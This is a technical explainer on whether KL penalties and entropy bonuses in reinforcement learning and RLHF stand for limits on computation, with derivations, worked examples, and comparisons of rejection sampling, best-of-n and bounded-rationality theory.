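# Do KL penalties and entropy bonuses in AI training stand for real limits on computation?

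## What do a KL penalty and an entropy bonus do to a learning agent?

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns by trial and error to earn a high score. Many training methods add a second term to that score. A KL penalty subtracts points as the program's behaviour moves away from a fixed starting behaviour, and an entropy bonus adds points for acting unpredictably. Chatbot developers have used the KL penalty since 2019 to keep a language model close to the version they started with. Robotics researchers use the entropy bonus so that simulated robots learn many ways of doing a task. The same formula appears in a theory of bounded rationality, the study of how to choose well with limited time, memory or computation. In that theory, the penalty stands for the effort of working out what to do. It is much less clear whether it stands for anything similar in a trained AI system.

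### Policy, reward, entropy and KL divergence

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt x and the action is a response y, so π(y|x) is the probability that the model responds to x with y. The model writes its response one token (a short piece of text) at a time, and the probability of the response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The reward r(x,y) is a number that scores the response, and E[r] is the average reward over responses drawn from π.

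Entropy measures how spread out a policy is. For a single prompt, leaving x out of the notation,

H(π) = −Σ π(y) ln π(y),

where the sum runs over all responses. A policy that always gives the same response has entropy 0, and one that picks evenly among n responses has the highest possible entropy, ln n. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, explain the formula by counting. Throw N balls at random into n equally likely boxes and ask how many arrangements produce a given set of proportions. For large N, the logarithm of that number divided by N approaches the entropy of the proportions. Balls can spread evenly in a vast number of ways, but they can all land in the first box in only one.

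The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two policies:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y) ln [π(y)/π0(y)].

Here π0 is the reference policy, the fixed policy that training penalizes the agent for departing from. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies agree. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Swapping the policies can change its value, so it isn't a true distance, although people often call it one. For example, if a policy always gives one response, and the reference assigns that response probability 0.01, the policy's divergence from the reference is ln 100, about 4.6 nats. With the two policies swapped, the divergence is infinite, because the reference sometimes produces responses that the other policy never does.

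Training uses the KL divergence with the trained policy first and the reference second, so the average runs over the trained policy's own outputs. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the penalty is then large when the trained policy puts much of its probability where the reference puts little. The penalty for dropping outputs is small by comparison. If a policy drops outputs that make up half of the reference's probability and keeps the rest in proportion, the KL divergence is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

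### Where the penalty enters training

The KL penalty became common through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training on human judgments of quality that no one can write down as a formula. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied RLHF to a language model with 774 million parameters, taking the KL term from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues. At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows instructions, and their version became the template.

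The training had three stages. First, about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, producing the supervised model. Next, labelers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings. The reward model is a separate network that gives each response a score, scaled so that the gap between two scores is the log-odds that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring response. A gap of 1 means that a labeler prefers that response 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Finally, a copy of the supervised model answered prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusted the copy in small steps towards answers that scored well.

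The penalty belongs to the last step, with the supervised model as the reference. A response does not earn its raw reward. It earns

R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β ln [π(y|x)/π0(y|x)],

where the coefficient β sets how strongly the penalty counts. In practice a program runs the response through both networks and subtracts one log-probability from the other, token by token. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the log ratio is the KL divergence, so training maximizes

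J(π) = E[r] − β KL(π‖π0).

The log ratio for a single response can be negative. This happens when the policy now gives that response less often than the reference did, and the penalty then adds to the reward.

Ouyang and colleagues used the KL penalty to limit over-optimization, in which the policy finds responses that the reward model overrates. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) wanted it to keep the policy exploring instead of collapsing onto a single kind of output, and to keep the policy's text similar to the text they had trained the reward model on. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, because their labelers judged only style. None of these researchers mentioned saving computation as a reason for the penalty.

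The KL penalty is no longer universal. Lambert describes it as the most popular form of regularization in RLHF as of 2026 (regularization means holding an optimizer back so that it does not fit its target too closely). But Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* of the accompanying course that many recipes for reasoning models and tool-using agents now leave it out, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models. The rewards in that kind of training often come from a program that checks the answer, and such rewards are much harder to over-optimize than those from a learned reward model.

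### The best policy under the penalty

Suppose training worked perfectly and found the policy with the highest J. A few lines of algebra show what it would be. For one prompt, write out the objective:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln [π(y)/π0(y)].

Take −β outside and move the reward inside the logarithm, using r/β = ln exp(r/β):

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / (π0(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

The quantity π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) is almost a probability distribution, except that its values need not add up to 1. Let Z be their sum, and divide by it:

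π*(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π0(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Substituting π* into the objective gives

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The policy π appears only in the last term, which is at most zero and equals zero only when π = π*. So π* is the unique optimum, and the objective's maximum value is β ln Z. π* is the reference with each response's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then all the probabilities rescaled so they sum to 1. Lambert calls it the reward-tilted reference.

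For example, a prompt might have only three possible responses, to which the reference gives probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the most common response has the lowest reward. At β = 1 the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying the probabilities by these gives 0.900, 0.245 and 0.074, which add up to Z = 1.219. Dividing by Z gives the new probabilities, 0.74, 0.20 and 0.06. The table repeats the calculation for smaller values of β.

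| β | Common | Uncommon | Rare | Average reward | KL from reference (nats) | Objective, β ln Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large (the reference itself) | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 1.81 | 3.67 | 0.89 |
| approaching 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4.61 (ln 100) | 2 |

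The first 0.12 nats of divergence nearly triple the average reward, while the last 0.93 nats, between β = 0.25 and β near 0, add only 0.19. The divergence cannot exceed ln 100 at any β, because the best response has reference probability 1/100 and a policy can at most give it every time. At β = 1, a policy that always gave the best response would score 2 − 4.61 = −2.61 after the penalty, while one that matched the reference would score 0.11.

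At the optimum, all three responses have the same reward after the penalty, so shifting probability from one to another cannot raise the total. With β = 0.25, the rare response has a reward of 2 and a log ratio of 4.43 nats, so its penalty is 1.11 and 0.89 remains. The uncommon response has a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.11, which also leaves 0.89. The common response has no reward, but the policy now gives it far less often than the reference did, so its penalty is negative and adds 0.89. This shared value equals β ln Z.

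Under this formula, the odds between two responses are their odds under the reference multiplied by exp(reward gap / β). At β = 1, each extra point of reward multiplies the odds by 2.7, and at β = 0.25, by about 55. A response that the reference never gives keeps probability zero, however large its reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β, so a value of β can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the rewards.

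All this describes the exact optimum. A real network moves towards it through many small adjustments based on a finite number of samples, and may stop well short.

### An entropy bonus is the same penalty with a uniform reference

Now let the reference be uniform, giving each of n responses probability 1/n. The KL divergence becomes

KL(π‖uniform) = Σ π(y) ln [n π(y)] = ln n − H(π).

Adding an entropy bonus α H(π) to the reward is equivalent to subtracting a KL penalty with coefficient α towards the policy that picks uniformly at random among the n actions. The two differ only by the constant α ln n, which does not depend on the policy. Gottwald and Braun point out that the counting argument already assumes a uniform reference, because its boxes are equally likely. If the boxes have unequal probabilities, the same argument gives the KL divergence instead of the entropy.

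The weight α is called the temperature, a term from statistical physics, where the optimum π(y) ∝ exp(r(y)/α) describes how particles spread over energy levels. In the three-response example, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, while the KL penalty with the same rewards and coefficient gave 0.74, 0.20 and 0.06. The difference comes entirely from the reference.

One can also split the KL penalty the other way:

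−β KL(π‖π0) = β H(π) + β E[ln π0(y)].

A KL penalty combines an entropy bonus with a reward for producing outputs that are likely under the reference policy. Ziegler and colleagues could therefore describe their penalty as serving as an entropy bonus, among other purposes.

### Acting over many steps

A robot or a game player makes a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation (the state, s) in which it makes the next. The usual tool for such problems is the Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action as the immediate reward plus the value of the next state, and the value of a state as the value of the best action available there. An agent that knows these values can plan far ahead by comparing only the values of the actions available now.

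Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, worked out the version for an agent with an entropy bonus at every step, building on earlier work by Emanuel Todorov and Brian Ziebart, and used it in an algorithm called soft Q-learning. The value of an action a keeps its form,

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)],

where s′ is the next state and γ, at most 1, discounts the future. The value of a state changes. In place of the maximum over actions stands a smoothed maximum,

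V(s) = α ln Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/α),

with an integral instead of a sum when actions are continuous, as they are for a robot's joints. The optimal policy is π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α). As α goes to 0 the smoothed maximum becomes the ordinary one, and the standard Bellman equation returns. With a KL penalty towards a reference that is not uniform, each term in the sum carries the weight π0(a|s), α becomes β, and V(s) is the quantity β ln Z from the derivation above.

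The penalty changes the value of a situation, and therefore how likely the agent is to make choices that lead to it. Suppose an agent first chooses between facing the three-response prompt and taking a sure reward of 0.5. The reference picks each with probability one half, and there is no discount. The ordinary Bellman equation values the prompt at 2, the reward of its best response, so the agent always chooses the prompt. Under the soft equation with β = 1, the prompt's value is 0.20 and the agent chooses it only 42% of the time. With β = 0.25, its value is 0.89 and the agent chooses it 83% of the time.

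The bonus also counts entropy in future states, so it does more than add noise to each action. Other things being equal, the agent does better in states that leave many good options open. In simulated experiments with swimming and walking robots, Haarnoja and colleagues found that policies trained this way explored better and gave a good starting point for learning related skills.

We can treat a language model's whole response as a single action, as Ouyang and colleagues did, or each token as a separate action. The optimum is the same either way, because the next state is always the text so far plus the new token, with no outside randomness.

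### Being optimal as an observed event

The same equations come out of a construction in which no one optimizes anything at first. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives the standard account and traces the idea to Todorov, Ziebart and others. Start with a model of how states and actions follow one another, in which the agent picks actions at random. Add to every time step an invented yes-or-no variable, O, which records whether the agent was "optimal" at that step, and set

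p(O = 1 | s,a) = exp(r(s,a)).

Rewards can't be positive here, or the probability of O = 1 would exceed 1, but subtracting the largest reward from all of them fixes this without changing any choice. Dividing the reward by a temperature reintroduces α. Suppose someone observes O = 1 at every step and uses Bayes' rule to infer which actions the agent probably took. If the environment is deterministic, each sequence of actions has probability proportional to exp of its total reward, which is the optimal policy under an entropy bonus.

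In the three-response example, shifting the rewards from 0, 1 and 2 to −2, −1 and 0 makes the chance of observing "optimal" 0.135 after the common response, 0.368 after the uncommon one and 1 after the rare one. Multiplying these by the prior probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 gives 0.122, 0.033 and 0.010, which rescale to 0.74, 0.20 and 0.06, the β = 1 row of the table. Levine uses a uniform prior over actions and notes that this loses no generality, since any other prior can be included in the reward.

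The construction fails when the world itself is random. Observing that everything went well is evidence about both the agent's actions and its luck, and Bayes' rule updates both. The value of an action then involves ln E[exp(V(s′))] in place of E[V(s′)]. A gamble that leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.01, and otherwise to one worth 0, has an expected value of 0.1, but the formula gives about 5.4. An agent that followed it would take excessive risks for a small chance of a large prize. Levine fixes this by holding the world's transition probabilities fixed and letting only the policy change, which recovers the soft Bellman equation exactly.

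### Bounded rationality, and the question

The formula also appears in decision theory. Classical economics describes a rational agent as one that picks the option with the highest expected utility (the economist's word for reward). Finding that option can take more computation than any agent has. Herbert Simon, an economist and computer scientist, argued in the 1950s that real decision makers look through the options until they meet one that is good enough, which he called satisficing. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) brought this concern into AI and applied the standard of rationality to an agent's program rather than its individual actions. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the same machine could run would do better at its task. Russell and Subramanian constructed agents that provably meet this standard and proposed that AI is the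 study of bounded optimality, though they acknowledged that this claim might not last.

In that account the limit is a fact about a machine: its speed, its memory and the programs that fit on it. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) puts the limit into the objective instead. Its agent starts with prior choice probabilities and deliberates to reach new ones. It maximizes expected utility minus an information cost, which is the KL divergence of the new probabilities from the prior ones divided by a "degree of rationality". If the degree of rationality is 1/β and the prior is π0, this is exactly the RLHF objective, with the same tilted optimum. As the degree of rationality rises from zero, the agent goes from acting on its prior without deliberating to finding the best option.

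The match is exact, but only between formulas, and Ortega and colleagues note that researchers disagree about how to interpret the quantities in theirs. They argue, based on the number of options an agent must inspect, that the KL term can be read as a measure of search effort. Other interpretations don't involve effort. For example, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) lists among its contributions a paper titled "RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference". In the table, the policy at β = 0.25 is 3.67 nats from its reference, but it is unclear whether that number measures any work a trained network has to do or only how far its answers have moved.

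## Why would anyone read the penalty as a cost of thinking?

Researchers in game theory and physics read this kind of term as a cost of thinking long before anyone used it to train chatbots. Standard game theory assumes that every player works out the best strategy, however hard the calculation. In 2004 Wolpert, in *Information Theory*, proposed that a player instead trades off its payoff against the entropy of its strategy, and described the entropy term as "naturally interpreted as a cost of computation". Wolpert starts with an onlooker who knows only a player's average payoff. The onlooker should guess the most random strategy that would earn that payoff, since any other guess would assume extra knowledge. The entropy term therefore comes from the onlooker's ignorance, and reading it as a limit on the player's computation is an interpretation.

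Ortega and colleagues start from the player's own search, and theirs is the fullest case for the reading.

### The regress, and an agent that runs out of time

Ortega and colleagues argue that the obvious way to model a thinker with limited resources, which is to subtract the cost of thinking from the payoff, does not make the thinker's problem any easier. Under this model, a chess player with a clock would weigh the quality of a move against the minutes spent finding it. Let U(π) be the payoff of a policy and C(π) the cost of evaluating it. An agent that maximizes U − C has a new payoff, U′ = U − C, and must find the best policy for it. Evaluating U′ also takes thought, at a cost C′, so an agent that allows for C′ must maximize U′ − C′, and so on without end. Each new problem is typically harder than the last. Ortega and colleagues conclude that no agent can fully account for the cost of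 its own deliberation, though it may still gain from thinking about how long to think.

In their alternative, the agent never weighs its costs. It tries to maximize U until its resources run out unexpectedly, then commits to whatever it has found. An onlooker can describe the result as the optimum of U − C for some penalty C, although the agent never calculated C. Formally, the agent works through a list of penalties in order of rising cost and finds the best policy for each. The computation stops at one penalty on the list, which is fixed in advance but unknown to the agent. Many chess programs work similarly, always keeping a move ready and improving it until time runs out.

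Calculating the ideal amount of thought itself takes thought, and this regress is a good reason not to ask an agent to do it. It is a weaker reason to stop subtracting a cost for thinking, because a designer can work out in advance how a machine should use its time. Russell and Subramanian's bounded-optimal programs avoid the regress in this way. The argument also fits RLHF poorly, because engineers write the penalty into the objective and choose β before training starts, and nobody interrupts a search. It applies to RLHF only if the trained policy looks like the result of a search that stopped at a point set by β.

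### Why the cost is a logarithm

To put a number on search, Ortega and colleagues imagine an agent that draws options at random from a set B until one of them falls in a smaller target set A. The set B holds everything the agent would consider, so it stands for prior knowledge. If a fraction p of the draws land in A, the number of draws N varies from one search to the next, and its average is E[N] = 1/p. They then look for a measure of the cost of getting from B to A that meets three conditions:

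- The cost depends only on p, and changes smoothly with it.
- Costs add up over stages. Narrowing a large set to a medium one, and the medium one to a small one, costs the same in total as going straight from large to small.
- A less probable target costs more.

A pack of cards shows what follows. A quarter of the cards are spades, one spade in 13 is the ace, and one card in 52 is the ace of spades. Over stages the probabilities multiply (1/4 × 1/13 = 1/52) while the costs have to add, so the cost function must satisfy f(pq) = f(p) + f(q). The logarithm is the only smooth function that does this and also rises as p falls. The result is

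cost = −(1/α) ln p = (1/α) ln E[N].

Here α is any positive constant, called the "degree of rationality". It equals 1/β and is unrelated to the temperature α of an entropy bonus. In RLHF notation, the cost of a search is β ln E[N].

The argument depends mostly on the second condition, which is open to doubt. The number of draws multiplies over stages instead of adding. If each card is replaced after it is drawn, it takes 4 draws on average to find a spade in a full pack and 13 to find the ace among the spades, but 4 × 13 = 52 to find the ace of spades in the full pack. If the penalty were proportional to the number of draws, it would be twice as large for two million draws as for one million. Under the logarithm it is only β ln 2 larger, the same increase as from one draw to two.

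The logarithm suits an agent that can rule out half of the remaining options at every step. *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty* (Gottwald and Braun, 2019) contrasts two ways of finding an item in a list. Checking a million items one by one takes up to a million comparisons. If the list is sorted, comparing the target with the middle item discards half of the remaining list each time, so about 20 comparisons are enough. Both methods remove the same uncertainty, but the effort required depends on the method and on which resource one counts.

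### From search to the KL penalty

The last step turns this cost into the familiar objective. Suppose the agent draws a response y from its prior π0 and accepts it with probability a(y), or else draws again. The responses it ends up with follow some new policy π. A little algebra splits the cost of the whole search into two parts:

β ln E[N] = E[β ln (1/a(y))] + β KL(π‖π0),

where the average runs over the accepted responses. The first part reflects how reluctant the agent is to accept the particular responses it ends up with. The second is the KL penalty. Ortega and colleagues now define the utility of a response as a constant minus its term in the first part, so that a response the agent accepts more readily has a higher utility. Minimizing the total cost of search then becomes the same thing as maximizing

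E[utility] − β KL(π‖π0).

They call this quantity the free energy, after its counterpart in physics.

In this derivation, the search cost has two parts, the KL term and the negative of the utility. The utility comes only from how likely the agent is to settle for each option. In RLHF, the reward comes from labelers' rankings, not from measured acceptance probabilities. In their own account, Gottwald and Braun treat utility and probability as separate until the agent starts optimizing.

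### Counting the draws

The agent can carry out this search by rejection sampling, a standard way to sample from one distribution by filtering samples from another. To sample from the reward-tilted distribution π*, it draws a response y from the reference and accepts it with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. If it rejects y, it draws again. The accepted responses follow π* exactly.

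In the three-response example (probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, rewards 0, 1 and 2), the agent at β = 0.25 always accepts the rare response, accepts the uncommon one 1.8% of the time and the common one 0.03% of the time. Each draw then has a 1.2% chance of ending the search, which takes about 84 draws on average. The general formula is

E[N] = exp(r_max/β) / Z.

This is also the largest value of the ratio π*(y)/π0(y), which equals exp(r(y)/β)/Z and peaks at the best response. At β = 0.25 the policy gives the rare response 84 times as often as the reference does, so it takes 84 draws on average. The same holds for any target. *Rejection sampling from shape-constrained distributions in sublinear time* (2021) gives the average number of draws as M, the bound on the ratio between the two distributions.

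| β | KL from reference (nats) | exp(KL) | Average number of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 1.1 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 2.5 | 26 |
| 0.25 | 3.67 | 39 | 84 |
| approaching 0 | 4.61 | 100 | 100 |

The KL divergence is the average of the log ratio, and an average cannot exceed the maximum, so exp(KL) is a lower bound on the number of draws. At β = 1 the KL divergence is only 0.12, while the logarithm of the number of draws is 1.80. At β = 0.25 they are 3.67 and 4.43. They are equal exactly when the policy keeps only part of the reference, without changing the proportions within that part. For example, a policy that keeps half of the reference's probability has a KL divergence of ln 2 and takes two draws.

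Exact rejection sampling can need far more draws than exp(KL). Suppose a reference gives some response once in a billion draws, and a policy gives it once in a thousand and otherwise copies the reference. The KL divergence is about 0.013 nats, so exp(KL) is about 1.013, but exact rejection sampling needs a million draws on average. An agent that tolerates small errors can use far fewer. Block and Polyanskiy, in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (2023), analyse a version that caps the ratio of policy to reference probability at a chosen limit M. About M ln(1/δ) draws then produce an accepted response with probability at least 1 − δ. In the example above, a limit just above 1 loses only the rare response, the one the policy made more common.

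Exact rejection sampling is impractical for long outputs. If training can raise the probability of each token by up to 10%, the ratio of a 200-token response's new probability to its old one can reach 1.1 to the power of 200, about 190 million. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) identifies the resulting low acceptance rate as the method's main difficulty, since the ratio often grows exponentially with the dimension of the data.

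### What the search gets right

Even so, the sampling picture has strengths. Ortega and colleagues simulated a search over one million options with a uniform prior. They set the utilities by squaring a million evenly spaced points between 0 and 1, then shuffled them among the options. They repeated the search 300 times for each degree of rationality α. Utility rose with search effort, with diminishing returns, and the number of options inspected grew roughly in proportion to α. For utilities of this shape, the formula gives about 19 draws and an average utility of 0.89 at α = 10, and about 199 draws and 0.99 at α = 100. Finding the single best option would require inspecting all one million.

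The number of options does not appear in the formula. Splitting every option into ten equally good versions changes neither Z nor r_max, so the agent needs no more draws. Prior knowledge reduces the effort, and an agent whose prior picks the best option needs only one draw. The agent can also inspect many options at once, because it can tell whether an option is good enough by looking at that option alone, whereas finding the best one requires comparing them all.

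The search also avoids the regress, because the agent never has to evaluate its own objective. The objective's maximum is β ln Z, and estimating Z takes far more samples than acting does. *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence* (2026) shows that when the ratio between the distributions has a fixed bound, the number of draws needed to get one sample within an error ε grows like ln(1/ε), while the number needed to estimate Z grows like 1/ε². For an error of 1%, that is about 5 draws for the sample and 10,000 for Z, before constant factors. Ortega and colleagues extend their sampler to sequences of decisions, where it picks a whole path without calculating the value of any situation along the way.

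The agent needs to know r_max, also called its target or aspiration level. If it sets r_max one point too high at β = 0.25, every acceptance probability falls by a factor of 55, and the search takes about 4,600 draws instead of 84. If it sets r_max too low, it accepts some mediocre responses as readily as the best one and no longer follows π*. A learned reward model has no known highest score, so an agent searching with one would have to guess r_max.

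A harder problem for this reading is that the tilted policy uses its draws inefficiently. Suppose each draw reduces the agent's reward by 0.02, and the agent wants the highest reward after this deduction. In the three-response example, its best plan uses a cut-off, accepting the first response that is either uncommon or rare. This takes ten draws on average and earns 1.1, or 0.9 after the deduction. A tilted policy that also averages ten draws (β of about 0.76) earns only 0.44 before the deduction, since it often accepts the common response. The cut-off plan has a KL divergence of 2.30 nats from the reference. A tilted policy with the same divergence earns more before the deduction, about 1.4, but needs about 56 draws. The tilted policy gets the most reward for a given KL divergence, but the cut-off plan is better for an agent that loses reward with each draw. The cut-off plan is also closer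 to what Simon meant by satisficing.

### Best-of-n

Language-model developers do search by drawing from a reference, usually by a simpler method called best-of-n. The system draws n responses, scores each one with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one, so the computation is easy to count. (Many papers on RLHF call this rejection sampling too.) *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses the number of responses drawn and scored as its general measure of computation when a system improves its answers at the time of use. This measure leaves out the size and design of the network.

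The number n also limits how far the result can move from the reference. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, proved that

KL ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Earlier work, including that of Stiennon and colleagues, used the right-hand side as the exact value, but Beirami and colleagues showed that it can be far too high. For example, if the reference has two equally likely responses and one is better, best-of-n soon returns the better one almost every time as n grows, and the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. With n = 1,000, the formula gives 5.9. The formula is accurate when every response is so unlikely that the n samples rarely include the same one twice.

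The bound also gives the minimum number of draws a best-of-n policy needs to move a given distance from its reference. Whatever the rewards, the policy needs more than 100 draws to move 3.67 nats, which is how far the tilted policy moves at β = 0.25. There is no maximum, because in the two-response case a best-of-n policy can use any number of draws without moving further.

Best-of-n and rejection sampling also get different rewards for the same average number of draws. In the three-response example, best-of-6 earns 0.53 on average, while the tilted policy that takes about six draws earns 0.32. At 84 draws, the tilted policy does better, earning 1.81 compared with 1.57 for best-of-84. Best-of-84 has a 43% chance of never drawing the rare response. Rejection sampling continues until it accepts a response, which sometimes happens early and sometimes takes several hundred draws.

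*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a variant that links the two methods. The system draws n responses and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(reward/β). As n grows, its output approaches the tilted distribution, and the remaining KL divergence shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. In the example, the paper's bound guarantees a gap below 0.07 nats with six draws at β = 1, but only with about 1,000 draws at β = 0.25.

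More search can reduce accuracy. When Huang and colleagues applied best-of-n to grade-school maths problems with an imperfect reward model, accuracy rose with n and then fell, as the method increasingly picked answers that the reward model overrated.

### Is information a stand-in for every resource?

A defender can accept all this and make the weaker claim that the KL divergence rises and falls with the time, energy or number of samples that a decision takes, even if it doesn't equal any of them. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (Gottwald and Braun, 2018) uses the KL divergence as a proxy for any resource, on the grounds that the use of every resource must grow with the amount of information processed.

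In their 2019 paper, Gottwald and Braun make this precise by breaking a decision into elementary computations. Each one moves a little probability from one option to another whose probability, relative to the prior, is already at least as high. They count as a cost function any measure that rises with every such step, which includes many measures besides the KL divergence. They prove that the cost of the tilted policies rises under every one of these measures as β falls. The draws in the table also rise with the KL divergence, from 6 to 26 to 84 to 100.

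They also find that the KL divergence is the only measure, up to a constant factor, for which splitting a decision into stages leaves the total cost unchanged. Under many other measures, making a decision in stages can cost less than making it all at once. They suggest that the KL divergence may therefore measure the part of the cost that no better strategy can remove. This fits the draw counts, for which exp(KL) is a lower bound.

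The theorem covers only policies on the path from the reference to the best response with the rewards held fixed. Off that path, a policy with a lower KL divergence can take more computation. For example, a policy that gives a one-in-a-billion response once in a thousand draws has a KL divergence of 0.013, while a policy that keeps half of its reference has one of 0.69. Rejection sampling needs a million draws for the first and two for the second. Even on the path, knowing that KL divergence and computation rise together lets us predict that a smaller β will take more computation, but not how much more.

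Another argument for the claim comes from physics and does not depend on any method of search. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) describes a gas molecule in a box. A piston pushes the molecule into a fraction p of the volume, which fixes its position more precisely and takes kT ln(1/p) of work, where T is temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Any agent is a physical system, so changing its choice probabilities must also take work. A coin, a door or a train can also store a bit by facing one way or the other, but each takes more work per bit than the molecule. The theory accounts for this difference with a conversion factor, which plays the role of β.

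This establishes only a minimum, which at room temperature is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, far less than any computer now in operation uses. The conversion factor for a real device could be almost anything, so the argument gives no reason why an engineer's choice of β should match it.

Some researchers use these penalties without making any claim about computation. Evans, Ardon and Ganesh (2025), in *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints*, want to simulate imperfectly rational people, and choose a penalty by how well it reproduces behaviour. In one experiment they consider, players repeatedly decided how many of 40 tokens to give to a common pool, and most changed their contribution by fewer than five tokens from one round to the next. KL divergence ignores which actions are close together, so if a player's prior is spread equally over all amounts except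 the current one, a change of one token is penalised as much as a change of 30. It is also infinite when a player does something the prior ruled out. Evans, Ardon and Ganesh propose a measure based on how far the probability has to move, which avoids both problems.

### Policy compression

So far each situation has had its own reference. Now let the agent face many situations s, each with probability p(s), and give it one default distribution over actions for all of them. Gottwald and Braun ask which default makes the average KL penalty smallest. The answer is the agent's own average behaviour, p(a) = Σ p(s) π(a|s). With this default the average penalty becomes the mutual information between situations and actions,

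I(S;A) = Σ p(s) Σ π(a|s) ln [π(a|s)/p(a)],

which measures how much an action reveals about the situation that prompted it. Policy compression is the trade-off that results: the agent seeks reward but pays for mutual information, so it gains from a policy that takes few bits to specify. Psychologists use it to explain habits, because an agent that pays this cost leans towards whatever it does most often.

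If four situations are equally likely and each needs a different action, a policy that always chooses correctly has a mutual information between situation and action of ln 4, or 1.39 nats. If the same action is right in all four, the mutual information is zero, however long the agent took to discover that action.

This quantity, often called policy complexity, differs from computational complexity, which is the amount of work needed to find out what to do. Finding the fastest route between two distant cities may mean comparing a huge number of roads, even if the answer is easy to follow because it stays on one motorway nearly all the way. A route across an old town centre can be quick to find, because there are few streets to compare, but hard to follow, because the driver has to remember a dozen turns. Policy complexity is a demand on memory, or on the channel that carries information from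 perception to action. An agent can have little of that capacity and plenty of time to think, or the reverse.

The RLHF penalty differs somewhat from both of these. Its reference is a language model that already responds differently to every prompt, so a policy can depend heavily on the prompt without being penalized if the reference depends on it in the same way. The penalty applies to the changes that training makes, and the KL divergence does not measure how much computation those changes require.

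*Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Braun, 2011) derived the KL cost from axioms about choice and left to future work how that cost relates to the time and memory a computer needs to find the best action. In 2015, Ortega and colleagues wrote that the exact relationship was still unknown. For agents that search by sampling, counting the samples they draw gives part of the relationship, but a trained network that writes its answer directly draws no such samples.

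## What else could the penalty be, if not a limit on computation?

Most researchers added these terms to training objectives for reasons other than limits on computation, and several derived the same formula without assuming that deciding takes effort. An entropy bonus or a KL penalty can make learning faster and more stable. The KL penalty also follows from treating the reward as evidence about which responses are good, or from protecting an agent against a reward that might be wrong.

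### A training aid

A learning agent can get stuck on a mediocre policy. Suppose it picks the worse of two options 99.9% of the time, although the other would earn one point more. Training moves the log-odds between the options in proportion to how fast the score rises as the log-odds shift toward the better one, and here that slope is only 0.001. An entropy bonus with a temperature of 1 raises the slope to about 0.008, because becoming less predictable now also adds to the score.

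Researchers usually credit the entropy bonus with encouraging exploration, but Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues looked for another mechanism in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (2018). They reasoned that the bonus can work only by making the estimated slopes less noisy or by changing the shape of the objective. To rule out noise, they calculated every slope exactly on a 5-by-5 grid with a small reward in one corner and a larger one in another. About 25% of random starting points led to the smaller reward without a bonus, and none did with a bonus that faded during training. The two solutions lay on flat stretches of the objective with a valley of bad policies between them, and the bonus opened a smooth path from one to the other.

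Ahmed and colleagues also trained simulated robots, setting the randomness of the actions directly. For a hopping robot and a walking one, the best learning rate was ten times larger at high randomness than at low, and the final reward was two to eight times as high. For a third robot, HalfCheetah, randomness made little difference to the final reward, so the benefit depends on the task.

The researchers scored every robot with the randomness switched off. In the theory of Ortega and colleagues, a limited agent chooses randomly when it runs out of resources, and choosing less randomly takes more search. Here the researchers removed the randomness after training without any extra search, which is what we would expect if the term were only a training aid.

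KL penalties can help in a different way when the reference moves, so that each new policy pays for its distance from the one before. Vieillard, Scherrer and colleagues (2020), in *Leverage the Average*, studied an agent that works in rounds. In each round it estimates the value q(a) of every action, with some error, and then updates its policy. If the penalty has coefficient λ, the update is the tilted formula again:

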